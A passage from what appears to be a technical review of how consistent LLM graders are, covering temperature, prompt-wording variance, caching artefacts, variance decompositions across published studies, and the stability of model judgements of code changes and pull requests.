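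### Miller's argument about temperature

Even if a grader meets every requirement and its reruns never differ, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a reason not to take this as precision. The paper, a guide to the statistics of language-model tests, advises against lowering the temperature merely to reduce variance.

Miller's example is a true-or-false test with one-token answers, but it applies directly to a grader that answers "pass" or "fail". At temperature 1, each review comment has some probability p of a pass. Suppose p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across comments. A pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, so a comment's average score over many runs is p, and the variance between comments is 1/12. For a single comment, the variance between runs is p(1 − p), which averages 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 over all comments, so the total variance is 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4.

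At temperature zero, the grader passes every comment with p above one half and fails the rest. Half the comments now always score 1 and half always score 0, so the variance between comments is 1/4 and the variance between runs is zero. The total variance for a single run is the same as before, but averaging over reruns will not reduce any of it.

If a team estimates the average pass rate from one run on 100 comments, the standard error is √(0.25/100), or 5 percentage points, at temperature zero or 1. Averaging ten runs at temperature 1 reduces the run variance from 1/6 to 1/60 and the standard error to 3.2 points. Averaging ten runs at temperature zero leaves the standard error at 5 points.

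In Miller's second example, p is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. Rounding then changes the average score as well, because three quarters of the comments have a p above one half.

| Spread of p | Temperature | Average score | Variance between comments | Variance between runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1/3 to 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/27 | 5/27 | 2/9 |
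| 1/3 to 1 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/16 | 0 | 3/16 |

In the second example, the total falls from 0.22 to 0.19, but the part that reruns cannot reduce grows about fivefold and the average moves by 8 percentage points. Didenko and colleagues report the two examples as one, although the average does not move in the first.

Miller treats variance between comments as a nuisance because the aim is an average over all of them. A team that wants to tell good comments from bad ones treats the same variance as signal, and for this team determinism exaggerates the grader's precision even more. In the first example, the generalizability coefficient of a single run over the run facet is (1/12)/(1/4), or 0.33, at temperature 1 and 1.00 at temperature zero. But a run variance of zero doesn't prove that the grader is precise. The grader has no more information about the comments than before, and it gives the same score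 to a comment with a p of 0.51, a near-tie, as to one with a p of 0.99.

There are still reasons to use temperature zero. Miller allows an exception when the purpose is to study the model at the new temperature. A team that will deploy its grader at temperature zero wants to know how it behaves there, and in the second example the correct pass rate for that grader is 3/4. For a one-token verdict, greedy decoding also returns, in a single call, the answer that would win a majority vote among many runs at temperature 1. This equivalence no longer holds when the grader reasons first. Messing notes that greedy decoding over a long chain of reasoning can commit to early tokens that don't reflect the wider distribution of answers.

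Miller offers two alternatives to lowering the temperature. If the interface returns token probabilities and the verdict is a single token, the team can use p as the score, which removes the run variance without rounding. Otherwise, the team can average several runs at the usual temperature. In the first example, two runs cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

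How much this matters depends on how many verdicts are borderline. If nearly every p is close to 0 or 1, rounding changes little, and even runs at temperature 1 would hardly differ. Messing's data on safety grading are closer to this case than to Miller's uniform spread. Graders rated 94% of the responses safe, and the variance was concentrated in the rest, which were borderline and on which the graders disagreed.

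### Varying the wording

Reruns can't show that a verdict is borderline if it always comes out the same way, so an investigator has to vary something else. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, proposes varying the wording of the grading instruction. In an earlier pilot, Zhu had a grader score 20 short answers twice and got identical scores. The resulting reliability of 1.000 would have been the same for a good grader or a bad one. Reruns also hold the wording constant, so they can't reveal the error that comes with whichever wording a deployment has to settle on.

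Zhu's design crosses 210 responses with three paraphrases of the instruction and keeps the responses and the marking checklist unchanged. A code-review version would cross 210 review comments with three paraphrases and keep the reference issues the same. This is the p × t design introduced earlier, with one score per cell. A fully deterministic grader has no run noise, so a rerun study would be useless. A wording study would be easier to interpret, because the residual is purely the interaction between comment and wording.

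Zhu tested the design on 200 simulated studies for each of four scenarios. In one scenario, the grader was perfectly deterministic once the wording was fixed. The true variance between wordings was 0.175 and the estimates averaged 0.177, compared with a variance of about 1 between responses. The dependability coefficient Φ for a single wording averaged 0.865, whereas rerunning the grader with the same wording would have given 1.000.

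Estimates from individual studies were far less accurate than their average. The estimated wording variance had a standard deviation of 0.183, larger than the true variance, and the 5th and 95th percentiles of Φ were 0.667 and 0.988. Three wordings provide only two independent comparisons, however many responses the grader scores. In this scenario, the standard deviation of the estimate is roughly the true component times √(2/(k − 1)) for k wordings, so going from three wordings to nine would halve it, while another thousand responses would barely change it. The same arithmetic applies to a study with three occasions.

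Zhu has not yet run the design on a real grader, and the simulated deterministic grader is unusually simple. Changing its prompt wording raises or lowers all scores equally, which can change which responses pass but not their ranking. A real paraphrase would probably affect some comments more than others, which would add to the residual variance and lower Eρ² as well as Φ.

The wordings must also be exchangeable, and the investigator has more control over them than over runs. Messing requires all variants to keep the same task or rubric, inserted content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring mode. "Rate the usefulness of this comment" and "Judge how useful this comment is" could belong to the same universe, but a version that adds "think step by step" could not, because it changes how the grader arrives at a score. If all the paraphrases come from one author or one language model, they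 may be too similar, and the study would then understate the variance.

### Uneven noise, single runs and cached answers

Engineers who rerun graders often find that most verdicts never change and a few change constantly. A single figure for run variance seems to misdescribe both groups, but it is an average over items, and Gleser and her co-authors did not assume that every item has the same variance. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the figure is the average of p(1 − p), where p is an item's probability of passing on a given run. Stanford AIMS Lab derives this quantity as the noise of a single graded response.

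The run variance is an average over comments, however, so it can hide instability concentrated in a few of them. Suppose one grader never changes its verdict on 95 of 100 comments and gives each verdict half the time on the other five. Its run variance is 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125. A second grader that gives every comment its less common verdict 1.3% of the time has the same run variance. Both graders add the same error to the average over 100 comments, but on any single comment the first is either perfectly stable or no better than a coin toss. Messing found large differences of this kind between subjects in safety grading, where replicate variance ranged from 0.001 for specialized advice to 0.033 for sex crimes. Teams that make decisions about single pull requests therefore need a list of the unstable items as well as the run variance.

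Uneven noise also makes the component hard to estimate from few items. If 5% of comments are unstable, a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none of them. Rare flips are also easy to miss, since a comment that gets its less common verdict 2% of the time has about a 90% chance of showing no change in five runs. Some software for estimating variance components also assumes that the noise is normally distributed with equal variance everywhere. Messing's model makes this assumption, but its bias stayed within 9% in simulations with four kinds of violated assumption.

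Repeated runs are also expensive, so many studies run each cell once, which merges run noise with the highest-order interaction in the design. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) measured how much models' answers to benchmark questions change under typos, extra spaces, paraphrases and similar alterations. Their full model splits the variance in correctness into components for question difficulty, prompt and run. With one run per cell, they could not estimate the run component, so they assumed it was negligible under nearly deterministic decoding. They state this assumption and call their prompt component an upper bound.

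The assumption is more plausible for some of the study's models than for others. The study ran Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature zero, but it ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and OpenAI's reasoning models don't allow temperature zero. GPT-5's apparent sensitivity to typos may therefore be partly ordinary sampling variation.

A team that plans to use several wordings with one run each can leave the interaction and run variance merged, because averaging reduces both by the same factor. It has to separate them only to decide whether to add runs or wordings. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), a study of benchmarks that language models grade, used three runs per cell for this reason. Repeating a random subset of cells once takes fewer runs. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the run variance is half the share of repeated cells in which the two runs disagree, so 4% disagreement means a run variance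 of 0.02, which the team can subtract from the merged component.

Repeated calls can also return a stored response instead of a new one, as happened at first in Anand's study. The calls went through a gateway, an intermediary service that passes requests on to the model. The gateway stored responses and, when it received the same request again, returned the stored copy without calling the model. As a result, 99.8% of the replicate cells initially contained byte-identical cached text, and the estimated run variance was zero. Anand warns that any study of grader reliability through such a gateway will find perfect self-consistency. The reuse of intermediate results described earlier is different because the model still generates a new answer.

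A team hopes for identical responses at temperature zero, so the text alone can't reveal that they were copied from a cache. The same repetition would look suspicious at temperature 1. Anand discovered the copying from repeated identifiers in the study's log, which recorded an identifier, the model version, the time and a fingerprint of the prompt for every response. Turning the cache off and checking that every response has its own identifier prevents the problem. Adding a random string to each request would also bypass the cache, but it would change the prompt and so mix wording variance into the runs.

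## How much variance comes from runs, prompts, models and items?

Studies of LLM graders outside code review differ widely in how much variance they attribute to each source. In one, 45% of the variance in ratings lay within questions. In another, the residual was 9%, and most of the variance came from the items. In others, the choice of grader model or the behavior of the system under evaluation mattered most. The results differ partly because the tasks differ, and partly because the studies varied and repeated different factors and divided up different total variances.

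### Disagreement over particular items

Messing gives the most detailed decomposition, for graders that decide whether a response is safe. The 141 items come from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons, and cover 12 kinds of hazard, including hate speech and self-harm. Messing crossed the items with five prompt wordings, three temperatures and three grader models, and ran every combination eight times. This took 50,760 calls and cost about $12.

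In the April 2026 version of the paper, the interaction between item and grader accounted for 43.9% of the variance in single verdicts, the largest share. Prompt wording and temperature each contributed less than 5%. A large interaction means graders disagree about which responses are unsafe, even if they reject about the same number. Similarly, two graders of code reviews could each reject 10 of 100 comments but choose different ones.

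Messing left out each grader in turn to check whether one unusual model had caused the result. The interaction remained one of the two largest components each time, with a share between 33% and 45%. The ranking is more informative than the exact percentage, which is 87% in a logistic model of the same verdicts. The small share for prompt wording is a lower bound, since Messing deliberately kept the five wordings similar.

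Essay scoring shows a similar pattern. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) compares seven language models with two trained human raters. Thirty learners of Chinese each wrote two stories based on pictures and two replies to emails, and every rater scored all 120 texts from 0 to 6. The students are the object of measurement, and tasks and raters are random facets. The table gives the variance components for the overall scores.

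| Source of variance | Stories, humans | Stories, models | Emails, humans | Emails, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.286 | 0.345 | 0.504 | 0.345 |
| Tasks | 0.090 | 0.037 | 0.103 | 0.000 |
| Raters | 0.091 | 0.036 | 0.096 | 0.000 |
| Students × tasks | 0.093 | 0.130 | 0.297 | 0.433 |
| Students × raters | 0.059 | 0.094 | 0.054 | 0.021 |
| Tasks × raters | 0.000 | 0.070 | 0.004 | 0.188 |
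| Students × tasks × raters, with residual | 0.068 | 0.311 | 0.088 | 0.396 |

The models differed less than the humans in average severity, but their last variance component was more than four times as large. Each model scored each essay only once, so that component mixes run noise with stable disagreement between models about particular essays. The study's methods section gives no temperature, so readers can't judge how much of the 0.311 or 0.396 a rerun would have changed. Data collection also took about 18 months, so differences between models may partly reflect when their scores were collected.

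With one rater and one task, the generalizability coefficient for stories was 0.57 for human raters and 0.39 for models, and for emails it was 0.54 and 0.29. The ordinary correlation between two raters of the same task is higher, at 0.54 for models on stories, because it treats the task as fixed. These estimates are rough because the study had only 30 students and two tasks of each type.

### Single scores and averages

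A later version of Messing's paper divides up the variance of the benchmark's average score instead of the variance of single verdicts. The choice of graders accounts for 43.8% of that variance, the items for 20.8%, the item-by-grader interaction for 16.7% and the prompt-by-grader interaction for 12.4%. The 43.8% measures how much graders differ in overall severity, which is different from what the earlier 43.9% measures.

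Averaging can change the ranking. With 141 items and three graders, there are 423 item-grader pairs, so the interaction's 43.9% is divided by 423 and shrinks to 0.10. A grader's overall severity affects all 141 items alike, so adding items does not reduce it. A severity component of only 0.8% would be divided by 3 and shrink to 0.27, more than twice what remains of the interaction.

A team that accepts or rejects individual review comments needs the variance shares for single verdicts, while a team that publishes an average score for a reviewing tool needs the shares for the average. Doubling the number of graders would cut the variance of the average by about 36%, because it halves every component that involves graders. Doubling the number of items would cut it by about 19%. The later version therefore recommends averaging over several graders first and then adding items, whereas the April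 version had called adding items the best use of resources.

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, report both kinds of figure for the same data. Five models, from Qwen 2.5 7B to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each answered the 80 two-turn questions of MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, ten times. The same five models then graded every answer once on a scale from 1 to 10, with the temperature at zero or the closest setting the provider allowed. The analysis treats each evaluated model separately. If n is the number of questions, m the number of answers to each, and k the number of graders drawn from a panel of K, the variance of a model's average score is

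σ²(question)/n + σ²(answer)/(nm) + σ²(residual)/(nmk) + [σ²(grader)/k] × (K − k)/(K − 1)

For Qwen, the four components, in the order of the formula, are 1.53, 0.27, 1.49 and 0.95, so graders account for 22% of the variance in single scores. With one answer per question and one grader, the first three components are divided by 80 but the grader component is not. The terms become 0.019, 0.003, 0.019 and 0.95, and the grader's share rises to 96%.

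The last factor in the formula is zero when the whole panel grades every answer. Any bias that all five graders share remains in the score, because the formula's target is the panel's average.

CyclicJudge has the graders take turns so that each scores the same number of answers. Their differences in severity then cancel out, with no more grading calls than a single grader would make. The researchers repeatedly drew small evaluations from their data, with five grading calls per question. The top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice in 51% of these evaluations when one grader did all the scoring, and in 20% when the graders took turns. Giving the single grader up to 50 calls per question did not help, because the extra calls all had the same bias.

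### Why more items can make confidence intervals worse

Overall severity also explains why a confidence interval can contain the true value less often as items are added. A common 95% interval uses only the spread of scores across items, and its width shrinks with the square root of the number of items. In a simulation by Messing, such intervals contained the true value 42% of the time in the smallest samples and only 7% in the largest. With more items, the interval narrows around the average score under one prompt and grader, which may differ from the average over all acceptable prompts and graders. Including three prompts in the design and the analysis raised the coverage to about 55%, and adding three graders raised it to about 85%.

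The problem is milder in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two responses is better. Messing had three graders judge 4,676 matches from the site under five prompt wordings. The coverage of intervals from a single prompt and grader was reasonable with 100 matches but fell to 78% with 2,000. Coverage stayed at 95% or above when the intervals also included the variance between prompts and graders.

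Some benchmarks report intervals that reflect only reruns of the same tasks, and these are narrower still. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests how well agents work in a command line, reruns 89 tasks, and its published intervals separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighboring models on the leaderboard. When Messing also counted the variation between tasks and between harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. A team that reruns its grader ten times and reports the standard error across runs leaves out the same kinds of variation.

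Messing also calculated the expected standard error and cost of 360 designs for the safety benchmark. The usual design, with 141 items, one prompt, one grader and one run, costs much more than the cheapest design with the same precision. For the same money, a design with fewer items and more graders would have a 9% smaller standard error.

Grading with three prompts and three graders, one run each, takes nine times as many calls as the usual design and cuts the standard error by 49%. The full experiment, with five prompts, three graders and eight runs, takes 120 times as many calls and reduces the error by only another 3%. Calls beyond about the first 1,000 bring little improvement. Reruns help little here because averaging over 141 items already makes run noise small, but they may still be worthwhile for decisions about single borderline items.

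### Ratings and forced choices

The form of the grader's answer also changes the variance decomposition. Messing had three graders, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, assess political texts written by four other models. In one experiment, they rated how conservative a text was on a Likert scale from 1 to 5, and in the other they chose between two texts. Each experiment crossed 150 items with five prompts, three temperatures and three graders, and repeated each combination eight times, for 54,000 calls.

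| Source of variance | Rating from 1 to 5 | Choice between two texts |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 72.4% | 13.1% |
| Graders | 1.7% | 20.7% |
| Items × graders | 12.8% | 29.7% |
| Residual | 9.1% | 31.4% |

Two texts of nearly equal conservatism might both get a rating of 3, and a small disturbance would usually leave both ratings unchanged. A forced choice doesn't allow a tie, so the same disturbance can reverse the result. This difference may not come entirely from the answer format, because a grader that sees two texts at once is also doing a different task. Still, a code-review grader that must decide whether a comment matches a reference issue also has to answer yes or no in borderline cases, so its run variance could be larger than that of a grader that gives ratings.

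*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared the two formats on 29 tasks from ten categories, including coding, writing and mathematics. Each task had two responses of similar quality. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared the responses 50 times and rated each response separately 50 times, all at temperature 1. The average ratings of the two responses differed by only 0.19 points for one grader and 0.36 for the other on a 10-point scale. The graders still usually picked the same winner, with an average of 13.6% of trials going against the majority.

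This instability varied widely between tasks. An average of 2.9% of trials went against the majority on 14 of the tasks, compared with 23.6% on the other 15. The coding tasks were among the least stable, at 39% for GPT-4o-mini and 22% for GPT-4.1-mini, but there were only three of them.

### Repeating the grader

Yagubyan's 50 ratings per response also provide a direct estimate of run variance at temperature 1. The reliability coefficients are 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, which leave 42% and 23% of the variance for noise. The paper also reports a pooled figure of 44.7% for the variance within questions, which it attributes to noise in the graders' output. This is higher than the figure for either grader, so it probably also includes differences between the two graders or between the two responses to a question, and the separate figures are better estimates of run variance.

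At temperature zero, Yagubyan repeated only the forced choices, ten times each. The share of trials that disagreed with the majority choice fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. One question still split evenly. The main experiment randomized which response came first, and GPT-4o-mini tended to favor the first one. If the temperature-zero trials used the same randomization, some of the remaining reversals came from response order and would not occur if a team resent identical input.

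*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested how much results vary between repeated runs at temperature zero for graders that decide whether an agent has completed a task on a phone. The researchers ran each underlying model three times on 100 recordings of agents. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0 to 4 percentage points across models. When they added simulated noise of this size to the results for all 30 graders in the benchmark, their main conclusions did not change. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and individual verdicts can change without affecting the total if the changes cancel out.

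### Repeating the system under evaluation

When an AI grader scores another AI system's output, both the output and the scores can vary between runs. In *EVA-Bench*, Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) separated these two sources of variance for voice agents that handle simulated phone calls, such as a request to rebook a flight. They ran each scenario several times and graded each resulting conversation several times, so gradings are nested in conversations and conversations in scenarios. In a code-review evaluation, a conversation would correspond to a review run and a repeated grading to a grading run.

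The researchers fitted a separate model for each agent and each graded quality. Differences between conversations in the same scenario accounted for 40.4% to 80.4% of the variance, differences between scenarios for 0% to 47.3%, and differences between repeated gradings for 5.5% to 37.5%. A share of 37.5% is enough to matter if a team grades each conversation once and acts on the result, so the paper's conclusion that the grader's noise contributes minimally is fair for 5.5% but not for 37.5%.

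The design also doesn't separate some causes of variance. The caller in each conversation is itself an AI system, so a second conversation can differ because the caller spoke differently. The researchers regenerated conversations in which the caller departed from its instructions, but smaller differences remain part of the variance between conversations. One grader with one prompt scored each quality, so the estimate for repeated gradings excludes any disagreement between graders or prompt wordings.

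Zhu and colleagues found much less variation between repeated outputs. On MT-Bench, the variance component for repeated answers was 0.27 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.24 for Llama 3.3 70B, but 0.08 for GPT-5.2 and zero for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The zeros replace negative estimates, which can occur when a component is small compared with the residual. They conclude that stronger models give more consistent answers.

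This does not contradict the result for voice agents, because the two studies measured different things. An agent that mishears one digit of a confirmation code can fail the whole task, while two differently worded answers to a general question can both deserve an 8. Code review may be closer to the voice task when the score depends on whether the reviewer found one particular bug, so a team can't assume that a strong reviewer model's scores will vary little between review runs.

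### Wordings and prompting strategies

The effect of the prompt depends heavily on which prompts a study includes. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) compared nine prompting strategies, including adding worked examples, asking for reasoning before the score, and translating the instructions into the language of the text. Four open-weight graders applied them to translations, summaries, answers to questions and mathematical solutions in 27 languages, producing over a million scores from 1 to 5. All strategies ran at temperature zero except one, which combined three answers sampled at 0.7.

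The choice of grader explained 8.7% of the variance and the choice of prompting strategy 1.2%. The interaction between them explained 5.6%, so strategies differed more in how they affected particular graders than in their average effect. For example, Gemma 3 gave scores that were on average 0.83 points higher with prompts in the language of the text than with the basic prompt, while Aya Expanse gave scores 0.32 points lower. A team that compares two prompts using one grader can't assume that the better prompt will also be better for another grader.

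These percentages are eta squared, the share of the total sum of squares that each factor explains. They describe only these four graders and nine strategies and do not estimate how much graders or strategies vary in general. The remaining variation, about 84%, includes differences between texts and languages as well as run noise.

The seven-to-one ratio is also an average over very different tasks. The grader explained 43.8% of the variance for summaries but 0.6% for translations, where language explained 32.5%. Almost all the texts were human-written reference texts, but one translation dataset contained machine translations of varying quality. Without that dataset, language explained only 3.0% of the variance in translation scores, and the grader's share rose to 4.8%.

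One unsuitable prompt can dominate a variance decomposition. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, prompt wording had little effect after Messing excluded one of the original five wordings for not keeping the same answer format. That wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and the system cut off many of the responses. If those responses had counted as wrong, the prompt-related share of the average score's variance would have risen to 70%.

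Yagubyan found that a second prompt changed the majority choice in 5 of 20 cases. Yagubyan calls the two prompts semantically equivalent, but the second also asked the grader to work step by step, so the result doesn't measure the effect of paraphrasing alone.

### Why the shares do not transfer

Like the coefficients, the shares depend on how much the items differ. In Yagubyan's study, the variance was about 0.36 within questions and about 0.44 between them. The two responses in each pair were deliberately similar, and nearly all were good, with average ratings of 9.3 and 9.4. If responses ranged from useless to excellent, the variance between questions might be 4. The same 0.36 within questions would then be 8% of the total instead of 45%, although the grader would be no more consistent.

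The question that graders answer can matter just as much. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models from different companies score 1,946 transcripts of calls between company managers and financial analysts. Each model scored each transcript once on each of 13 measures, such as sentiment and political risk, at temperature zero. On average, the transcripts accounted for 34.4% of the variance, the models' overall severity for 33.4%, and the residual for 32.2%. But with the same texts, models and temperature, the transcripts' share was 74% for sentiment, 13% for the company's integrity and 4% for the proportion of specific words, such as names, dates and amounts of money.

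The 4% is surprising because the prompt for that measure explicitly told the models to count the specific words and divide by the total number of words. The models identified very different numbers of specific words, and their counts of total words ranged from about a tenth of the true number to more than twice that number. Substituting the true word count raised the average rank correlation between models from 0.23 to 0.47. Precise instructions in a code-review rubric may therefore not make graders agree if they require something the models do badly, and ordinary software could do the counting instead.

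A grader's severity can depend on the task. In Zhu and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient of the five graders on MT-Bench but one of the harshest on MindEval, a test of conversations about mental health. A correction for leniency estimated on one benchmark would have made Gemini's scores less accurate on the other.

The variance shares also depend on which graders are included. Several versions of one company's model may agree more than models from different companies, and one weak grader can inflate the grader component and its interactions. In the multilingual study, Gemma gave much lower scores than the other graders only under the basic prompt, which increased the interaction between grader and prompting strategy. Newer models may also agree more. Boustanifar and Mansouri found that disagreement narrowed with newer frontier models, though a substantial gap remained.

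The residuals are not comparable either. Some include variance from random sampling at temperature 1, and some include interactions that the study did not separate from run noise. A large residual may therefore reflect disagreement that would recur in every rerun.

A team that evaluates code reviews can best use the published variance shares as a list of what to check. In several of these studies, graders disagreed widely over particular items, so it is risky to base a general claim on one grader model. The team can't work out how many runs or graders it needs from the published percentages, because its own pull requests, rubric and models will have different variance components. Absolute variances, reported on the score's scale, carry over somewhat better than shares, but only between similar graders, scales and tasks.

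### What each study can attribute to runs

Few of these designs can isolate the variance between grading runs, and fewer still do so at temperature zero.

| Study | What it repeated | What it can attribute to runs | What it cannot separate or show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messing, safety and political texts | Eight gradings of every combination, at three temperatures | The residual, which is mostly run noise averaged over the three temperatures | The share at temperature zero alone; small three-way interactions stay in the residual |
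| Song and colleagues, essays | Nothing | Nothing | Run noise from a model's stable reaction to one essay |
| Zhu and colleagues, conversations | The evaluated model's answers, with one grading of each by every grader | Variation between runs of the evaluated model | Grading runs from the interactions between graders, questions and answers |
| Yagubyan, pairs of responses | 50 ratings and 50 choices at temperature 1; 10 choices at temperature zero | 42% and 23% of the rating variance for the two graders at temperature 1 | A share at temperature zero; reversals there may partly reflect the order of the responses |
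| *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* | Three gradings at temperature zero on 100 recordings | A standard deviation of 0 to 4 percentage points | How large a share of the total variance this is |
| Bogavelli and colleagues, voice agents | Both conversations and gradings | 5.5% to 37.5% for grading runs, separately from the variation between conversations | The agent's variation from the simulated caller's; the effects of other graders or wordings |
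| Mehrabi and colleagues, multilingual texts | Nothing, apart from one strategy that merged three answers into one score | Nothing | Run noise from differences between texts and other unexplained variation |
| Boustanifar and Mansouri, transcripts | Nothing | Nothing | Run noise from a model's stable reaction to one transcript |

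## How stable are LLM judgements of code changes and reviews?

In February 2025, Klishevich and colleagues published an early direct test of whether a language model assesses the same code change the same way twice. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.2 90B Vision. All four models date from 2024, so the results may not hold for current ones. Each model answered five questions about each of 70 Java commits, using prompts of about 100, 350 and 750 words. The researchers ran every combination five times at temperature zero, producing 21,000 answers.

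Two questions asked how many hours the work would take, with options from 1 to 89. The other three asked for one of five levels, such as "Poor" to "Excellent" for maintainability. The researchers measured consistency with Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when the answers in two runs rise and fall together perfectly across commits and 0 when they are unrelated. The table shows the average correlations beside figures for human experts from an earlier study by several of the same researchers.

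| Question | Human experts | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours to write the code | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Hours including testing and debugging | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Author's experience | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Difficulty of the problem | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Maintainability | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

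The human column is not comparable with the others. It contains an intraclass correlation, ICC(2,k), which corresponds to the dependability coefficient Φ for the average of k raters. It measures agreement between different people after averaging has removed part of their disagreement, whereas the model columns measure agreement between single runs of one model. If the human figure of 0.81 came from ten raters, for example, the coefficient for a single rater would be 0.30. Matching the human figure therefore does not show that a model is as reliable as a human expert.

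For the models, the correlation estimates the share of variance in single answers that recurs when the same model gets the same prompt again. GPT-4o's 0.55 for maintainability means about 45% of the variance was run noise. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging five runs would raise the reliability to 0.86, but only as a measure of GPT-4o's judgements under that prompt.

A high correlation can also come from a few unusual commits. If a model rated 69 commits "Good" and one "Poor" in every run, the correlation would be 1.00, but the ratings would hardly distinguish between commits. One commit that is estimated at 89 hours in every run can also keep the correlation high even when the runs disagree a lot about the small commits.

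### What a variance decomposition could have added

Correlations don't measure shifts in the average. Suppose one set of answers estimates four commits at 1, 2, 3 and 5 hours, and another estimates them at 2, 3, 5 and 8. Every estimate has moved up one step on the scale, which a team using the estimates to plan its work would notice, but the correlation is 0.996.

Such shifts are most likely between models or between prompts. Klishevich and colleagues calculated the correlations separately for each combination of model and prompt length and then averaged them, so their analysis never compared the answers of two models or two prompts. The data would allow this comparison, because the design is a nearly complete G study. With c for commits, m for models, t for prompt lengths and r for runs, the model for any one question is

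X꜀ₘₜᵣ = μ + ν꜀ + νₘ + νₜ + ν꜀ₘ + ν꜀ₜ + νₘₜ + ν꜀ₘₜ + νᵣ:꜀ₘₜ

This gives eight variance components. The commit component is the signal. The model component measures how much the models differ in overall level, and the commit × model component measures how much those differences vary from commit to commit. The prompt and commit × prompt components do the same for prompt length. The two remaining interactions show whether the effect of prompt length depends on the model, or on the model and commit together. The last component is run noise alone, because the researchers repeated every combination of commit, model and prompt.

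Each question has 840 cells with five answers each, enough to estimate the average run noise precisely. The model and prompt components would be much less certain because there are only four models and three prompt lengths. The 350-word prompt also asks the model to explain its reasoning briefly before answering, while the 100-word prompt does not. Prompt length is therefore best treated as a fixed facet, and its component would reflect the effect of extra guidance rather than of paraphrasing. The design also has no occasion facet, so it can't measure how the answers would change from week to week.

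### Repeated verdicts on pull requests

A more recent experiment found much less stability in a grader of whole pull requests. *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) describes a tool that checks whether a pull request contains evidence that someone verified the change. For example, it checks whether a changed interface comes with an integration test, which tests several parts of a program together. A language model makes three such checks, and a fixed rule makes a fourth, for unit tests, based on the changed files and the names of existing tests. The possible results include "matched", when both the work and its test are present, "build-only", when the test is missing, and "not applicable", when the change does not call for that check. The tool also gives numerical scores.

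Dautovi and Wu scored 19 pull requests three times each with an identical prompt. The grader was Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model, run on a local server at temperature zero with its output restricted to a fixed format. The overall score was the same in all three runs for only 5 pull requests, and it differed by at least a full point for 10. The researchers suspect that the batching effects described earlier caused these differences, but they did not test this by processing one request at a time.

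The results of individual checks changed in 56 of 228 comparisons between runs (25%). These comparisons include a check made by a fixed rule rather than by the model. If none of the changes involved that check, the model's results changed in 56 of 171 comparisons (33%). In a separate comparison, the rule's result never changed, while the model's results changed in 26% to 39% of reruns, depending on the check.

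Taking a majority vote over three runs reduced the rate of changed results only from 21.1% to 17.6%, and the sample was too small to distinguish this from no improvement. If every check had two possible results and the same chance of giving the less common one, a majority vote should have reduced the rate to about 8%. The reduction may have been smaller because most of the changes came from borderline cases, where two results were almost equally likely. In such cases, a majority of three runs is nearly as unpredictable as a single run.

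Dautovi and Wu used the tool to score 1,454 pull requests by coding agents and the same number by people, once each. The agents' pull requests averaged 4.38 and the people's averaged 3.47. Independent random errors would largely cancel when averaged over this many pull requests, so an unstable grader can still detect a difference between groups. But errors that favor one group would not cancel, and they could not rule out such errors.

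They also asked two people to label 25 pull requests and set a target of 80% agreement between the tool and the human labels on every check. After the raters and the first author resolved the raters' disagreements, the tool agreed with the final labels between 4% and 60% of the time. The raters' original labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.154, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. With such weak agreement between people, the labels can't show how accurate the tool is. The fixed rule gave the same result on every run but agreed with the final labels only 44% of the time.

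### The same code with a different description

Text that accompanies the code can change a verdict more systematically than a rerun does. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, had models choose between two proposed repairs, one that had passed tests and one that had failed them. Without any added text, Qwen3-4B chose correctly 74% of the time when the correct repair came first and 80% when it came second. Adding a note that described the first repair as a refined revision and the second as the original draft raised accuracy to 84% when the correct repair came first and lowered it to 68% when it came second.

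Accuracy averaged over the two positions hardly changed, falling from 77% to 76%, but the share of choices that went to the first repair rose from 47% to 58%. An experiment that always listed the correct repair first would therefore have made the note look helpful.

These percentages apply only to usable verdicts. The general-purpose Qwen model returned a verdict in the required format for about 44% of inputs and often kept writing until it reached the length limit. If a grader fails more often on difficult code, the remaining verdicts may make it look more stable than it is.

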